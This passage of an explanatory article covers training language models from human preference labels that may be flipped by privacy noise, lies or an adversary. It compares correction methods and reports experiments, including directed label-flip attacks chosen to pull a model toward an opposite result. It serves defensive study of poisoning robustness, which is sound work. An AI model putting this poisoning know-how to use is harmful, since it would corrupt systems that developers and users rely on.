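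*Label smoothing*, a common alternative, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one: (1 − *e*) L(A) + *e* L(B). This makes the model less confident in every label, but it doesn't undo the flips. With *e* = 0.2 and an observed 68%, smoothing trains the model towards 61%, which is further from the true 80%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both methods by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 comparisons, flipped each label with probability 0.4, and had a separate model score the sentiment of the finished reviews. The corrected loss scored 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for smoothing. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. Applying the correction to a reward model raised the RLHF score from 0.78 to 0.94. The test favoured the correction, because the flips were random and the researchers had kept only comparisons in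 which one review was clearly more positive.

### What the correction costs

The correction magnifies sampling error along with the true signal, multiplying the variance of the observed share by 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The table assumes that 80% of people truly prefer A and that 1,000 people answer.

| Flip rate *e* | Variance multiplied by | Corrected estimate, with 95% margin | What 10,000 comparisons are worth |
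|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% ± 2.5 points | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 80% ± 3.4 points | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 80% ± 4.8 points | 3,600 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 80% ± 7.5 points | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 80% ± 15.4 points | 400 |

The last column comes from *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), which shows that random flips reduce the effective number of comparisons from *n* to (1 − 2*e*)²*n*. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise find that the corrected loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels.

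The correction also changes how the model learns. In ordinary DPO, a label's push on the model starts near 1 if the label is strongly unexpected and fades towards 0 as the model learns to fit it. The corrected loss adds a constant *e*/(1 − 2*e*) to that push, which is 0.33 at *e* = 0.2 and 2 at *e* = 0.4. False labels get the extra push too, so the method relies on true labels outnumbering them among similar comparisons.

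### Where the flip rate comes from

The value of *e* is most reliable when the noise is added by design. If software on labelers' devices randomly reverses a quarter of their choices, *e* is 0.25 for that noise. Correcting for it recovers the choices people entered, including any lies.

An audit using questions with known answers can help a developer estimate how often people lie. It measures how often they choose the worse output, at least where one output is plainly worse. When several people judge the same comparisons, the developer can also use the error tables that Huang and colleagues estimate for each labeler. These tables list different kinds of error separately, so the developer can tell a labeler who reports too many ties to avoid taking sides from one who flips answers at random.

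Without either, the developer has to guess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, but a shared grievance could produce many more false answers on one subject and none on another. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend trying several values and keeping the one that works best on comparisons left out of training. This is risky if those comparisons contain the same lies, because the best-scoring value may be the one that reproduces them.

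A wrong guess can change the result considerably. Here the observed share is always 68%:

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected share | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 0.35 | 110% | None |

If everyone was honest, assuming a flip rate of 0.2 nearly doubles the gap. A developer who gets an impossible share, such as 110%, can tell that the guess is too high, but the other rows all look plausible.

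### Assuming only that some answers are false

A developer can also assume less about how the errors arise. If up to a fifth of all answers are false, in either direction, the true share behind an observed 68% could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. The flip-rate correction narrows this to 80% only by assuming that the errors are random. Collecting more answers doesn't narrow the range if the same fraction of them may be false.

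Two papers from 2024 brought this weaker assumption to RLHF. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues assumed an adversary could manipulate both the outputs and the labels in a fraction of the data, while Bukharin and colleagues considered only flipped labels. Both groups treat the false answers as fixed, whereas the pessimistic median is meant to remove the reason for giving them.

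Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, identify limits in both papers. They found an error in one of Mandal and colleagues' proofs, and they note that Bukharin and colleagues' guarantee covers the reward model but not the system trained with it. In their own analysis, an adversary inspects the data and then sets the labels of a fraction *α* of the comparisons. The trained system falls short of the best one by at most roughly

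constant × √*α* + constant × √(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features that determine an output's value and *n* is the number of comparisons. More data shrinks the right-hand term but leaves the other unchanged. Quadrupling the fraction of false labels doubles the left-hand term.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to limit the damage during training. In the paper's simple models, the effect of flipping a label depends only on how much the two outputs' features differ, so the developer can calculate each label's potential effect in advance, without knowing which labels are false. The method leaves out the *K* comparisons with the largest potential effects, where *K* is the largest number of false labels the developer thinks the data could contain. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them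 less weight.

The guarantee fails if *K* is too low. If *K* is too high, the developer throws away good data, losing the comparisons in which the two outputs differ most.

### When privacy noise and lies combine

When a developer randomizes answers for privacy, a false answer has more influence if it enters the data after the randomization than before it. Suppose software reverses a quarter of choices at random, and a later correction accounts for the reversals. If a frightened labeler picks the safe answer, the software treats that lie like any other choice, and after the correction it counts, on average, as one ordinary false vote. But the correction multiplies any change made after the randomization by 1/(1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the share of choices reversed. An intruder who edits the stored data, or a labeler who bypasses the software, therefore has twice as much influence.

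Zhou and colleagues prove that their upper limit on the damage from corruption grows by the same factor when corruption comes second. They believe this increase is unavoidable when the comparisons cover all the relevant features well, but suspect that a better analysis could reduce it in the general case.

They also tested both orders with GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about personal finance, in which the preferred answer was always the less risky one. They made a random tenth of the labels false, either before or after adding the privacy noise. All the systems used the corrected loss, and Llama 3 70B judged their answers against those of the starting model.

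| Chance that privacy noise flips a label | When the false labels entered | Labels wrong at the end, on average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | Before the noise | 32% | 69.6% |
| 27% | After the noise | 34% | 65.4% |
| 38% | Before the noise | 40% | 64.4% |
| 38% | After the noise | 44% | 58.6% |

The results agree with the theory, although win rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 points. The worse order also left more labels wrong, because noise added before the corruption cannot turn a false label back into a true one. This partly explains why later corruption does more harm.

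*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss to limit the effect of a single false label. If a model gives A a 99.9% chance and the label is B, the usual loss is 6.9, and it rises without limit as the model becomes more confident. The new loss squares the difference between the predicted probability and the label, so without privacy noise it cannot exceed 1. The paper's guarantees extend beyond the linear models of the earlier paper. Order still matters, but the upper bound on the damage grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − 2*e*).

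In a test on the same financial data, each label had a 38% chance of being flipped for privacy, and a tenth of the labels were made false. When the false labels were introduced before the privacy flips, the method won 67.0% of comparisons with the new loss and 64.2% with the usual one. When they were introduced afterward, it won 60.0% and 59.8%. The new loss therefore helped mainly against labels falsified before the flips.

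In their analysis of *central* privacy, where the collector receives the real answers and adds randomness during training, the effects of privacy and corruption add rather than multiply. But respondents have to trust the collector with their real answers, which distrustful people are reluctant to do. The version in this analysis would also take too much computation to use in practice.

### Random flips and directed flips

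Yang and colleagues tested random and directed label flips on 160,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit discussions. They trained a simple model that scores answers using 384 features from a small language model. In three of the four conditions, they flipped 30% of the labels. They chose these labels at random in one condition, chose those whose flips could have the largest effect in another, and in the third chose those whose flips would together pull the system towards a chosen opposite result.

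The table shows how much each system's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a system trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. Zero means no difference. The measure doesn't show whether the answers were good.

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Flips towards an opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
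| Corrected loss with the true flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Leaving out the comparisons with the largest potential effects | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Ordinary DPO with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

The corrected loss did best against random flips. When labels were flipped towards an opposite result, it moved the system almost four times as far as ordinary DPO did, even though it used the correct flip rate of 30%. Its extra push helps when false labels point in different directions and cancel out, but does harm when they all point the same way.

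Leaving out comparisons worked well when the flips were exactly where the method was designed to find them. When the flips were towards an opposite result, it removed only 42% of the false labels and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The penalty helped there, but it moved the system by 0.069 even when every label was true. In further tests on three datasets, the penalised methods beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were false, but could do more harm than good when fewer were.

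Another method in the comparison gives less weight to labels that are hard for the model to fit. It scored 1.066 against the flips towards an opposite result, about as badly as the corrected loss. A hard-to-fit label may be false, but it may also be an honest answer on a subject where most people are lying.

The researchers chose which labels to flip using knowledge of the whole dataset and the training method, so distrustful labelers could hardly coordinate their false answers as effectively. The researchers also chose the flips for their effect on training, not by subject or group, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage labelers would do if they shared a fear of criticising a government.

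In the earlier example, 55% truly prefer A, but a fifth of A's supporters report B, so the observed share is 44%. Correcting with *e* = 0.2 gives 40%, which is further from the truth. Using the actual proportion of false answers, 11%, gives 42%. Correcting with a single flip rate only widens the lead already in the data, so it cannot restore a majority that false answers have reversed.

The developer needs a separate rate for each direction. Rearranging the earlier formula for a group in which a share *d* of A's supporters report B and a share *e* of B's supporters report A gives

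true share = (observed share − *e*) / (1 − *d* − *e*).

With *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0, the observed 44% becomes 55%. But the answers alone can't supply *d* and *e*.

The assumed rates of false answers also have to differ by subject. In an earlier example, random inversions cut the share on a sensitive question from 80% to 68%, just below an honest 70% on a point of style. Correcting both with *e* = 0.2 gives 80% and 83%, so the point of style still ranks higher, although its true share is only 70%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss in which the chance of a flip varies between comparisons. That fits distrust better than a single rate does, provided the developer can find out where people lie.

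Methods that assume only a fraction of the labels are false can miss the same problem. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comparisons concern politics and 100 of those have false labels. The false labels make up only 1% of the whole dataset but 20% of the political comparisons. A guarantee about average performance over all subjects could still hold even if the system's political answers changed considerably.

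### What to report about robustness

A developer who reports that training "tolerates 30% false labels" should also say which labels were false in the test. If the people giving feedback might distrust the developer, a more informative test would flip labels on one sensitive subject in one direction. For example, the developer could take the labels that favour criticism of a government, switch a fifth of them to favour the cautious answer, retrain, and score the system's political answers separately. Retraining with the same number of labels flipped at random would show how much the direction matters.

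The developer should also publish the scores with no added flips, because a method that learns little from anyone can look stable. If it corrects for a flip rate, it should say where the rate came from, give results for the other plausible values and state how many clean comparisons would be as informative as the data. If it randomizes answers, it should say who could alter them afterwards.

Such tests start from labels that may already contain lies, so they measure how adding more lies would change the system, not the effect of any lies already there. For important comparisons, the developer can also count how many false answers would be enough to produce the result. If 520 of 1,000 people chose the cautious answer, 21 false answers could have produced that majority.
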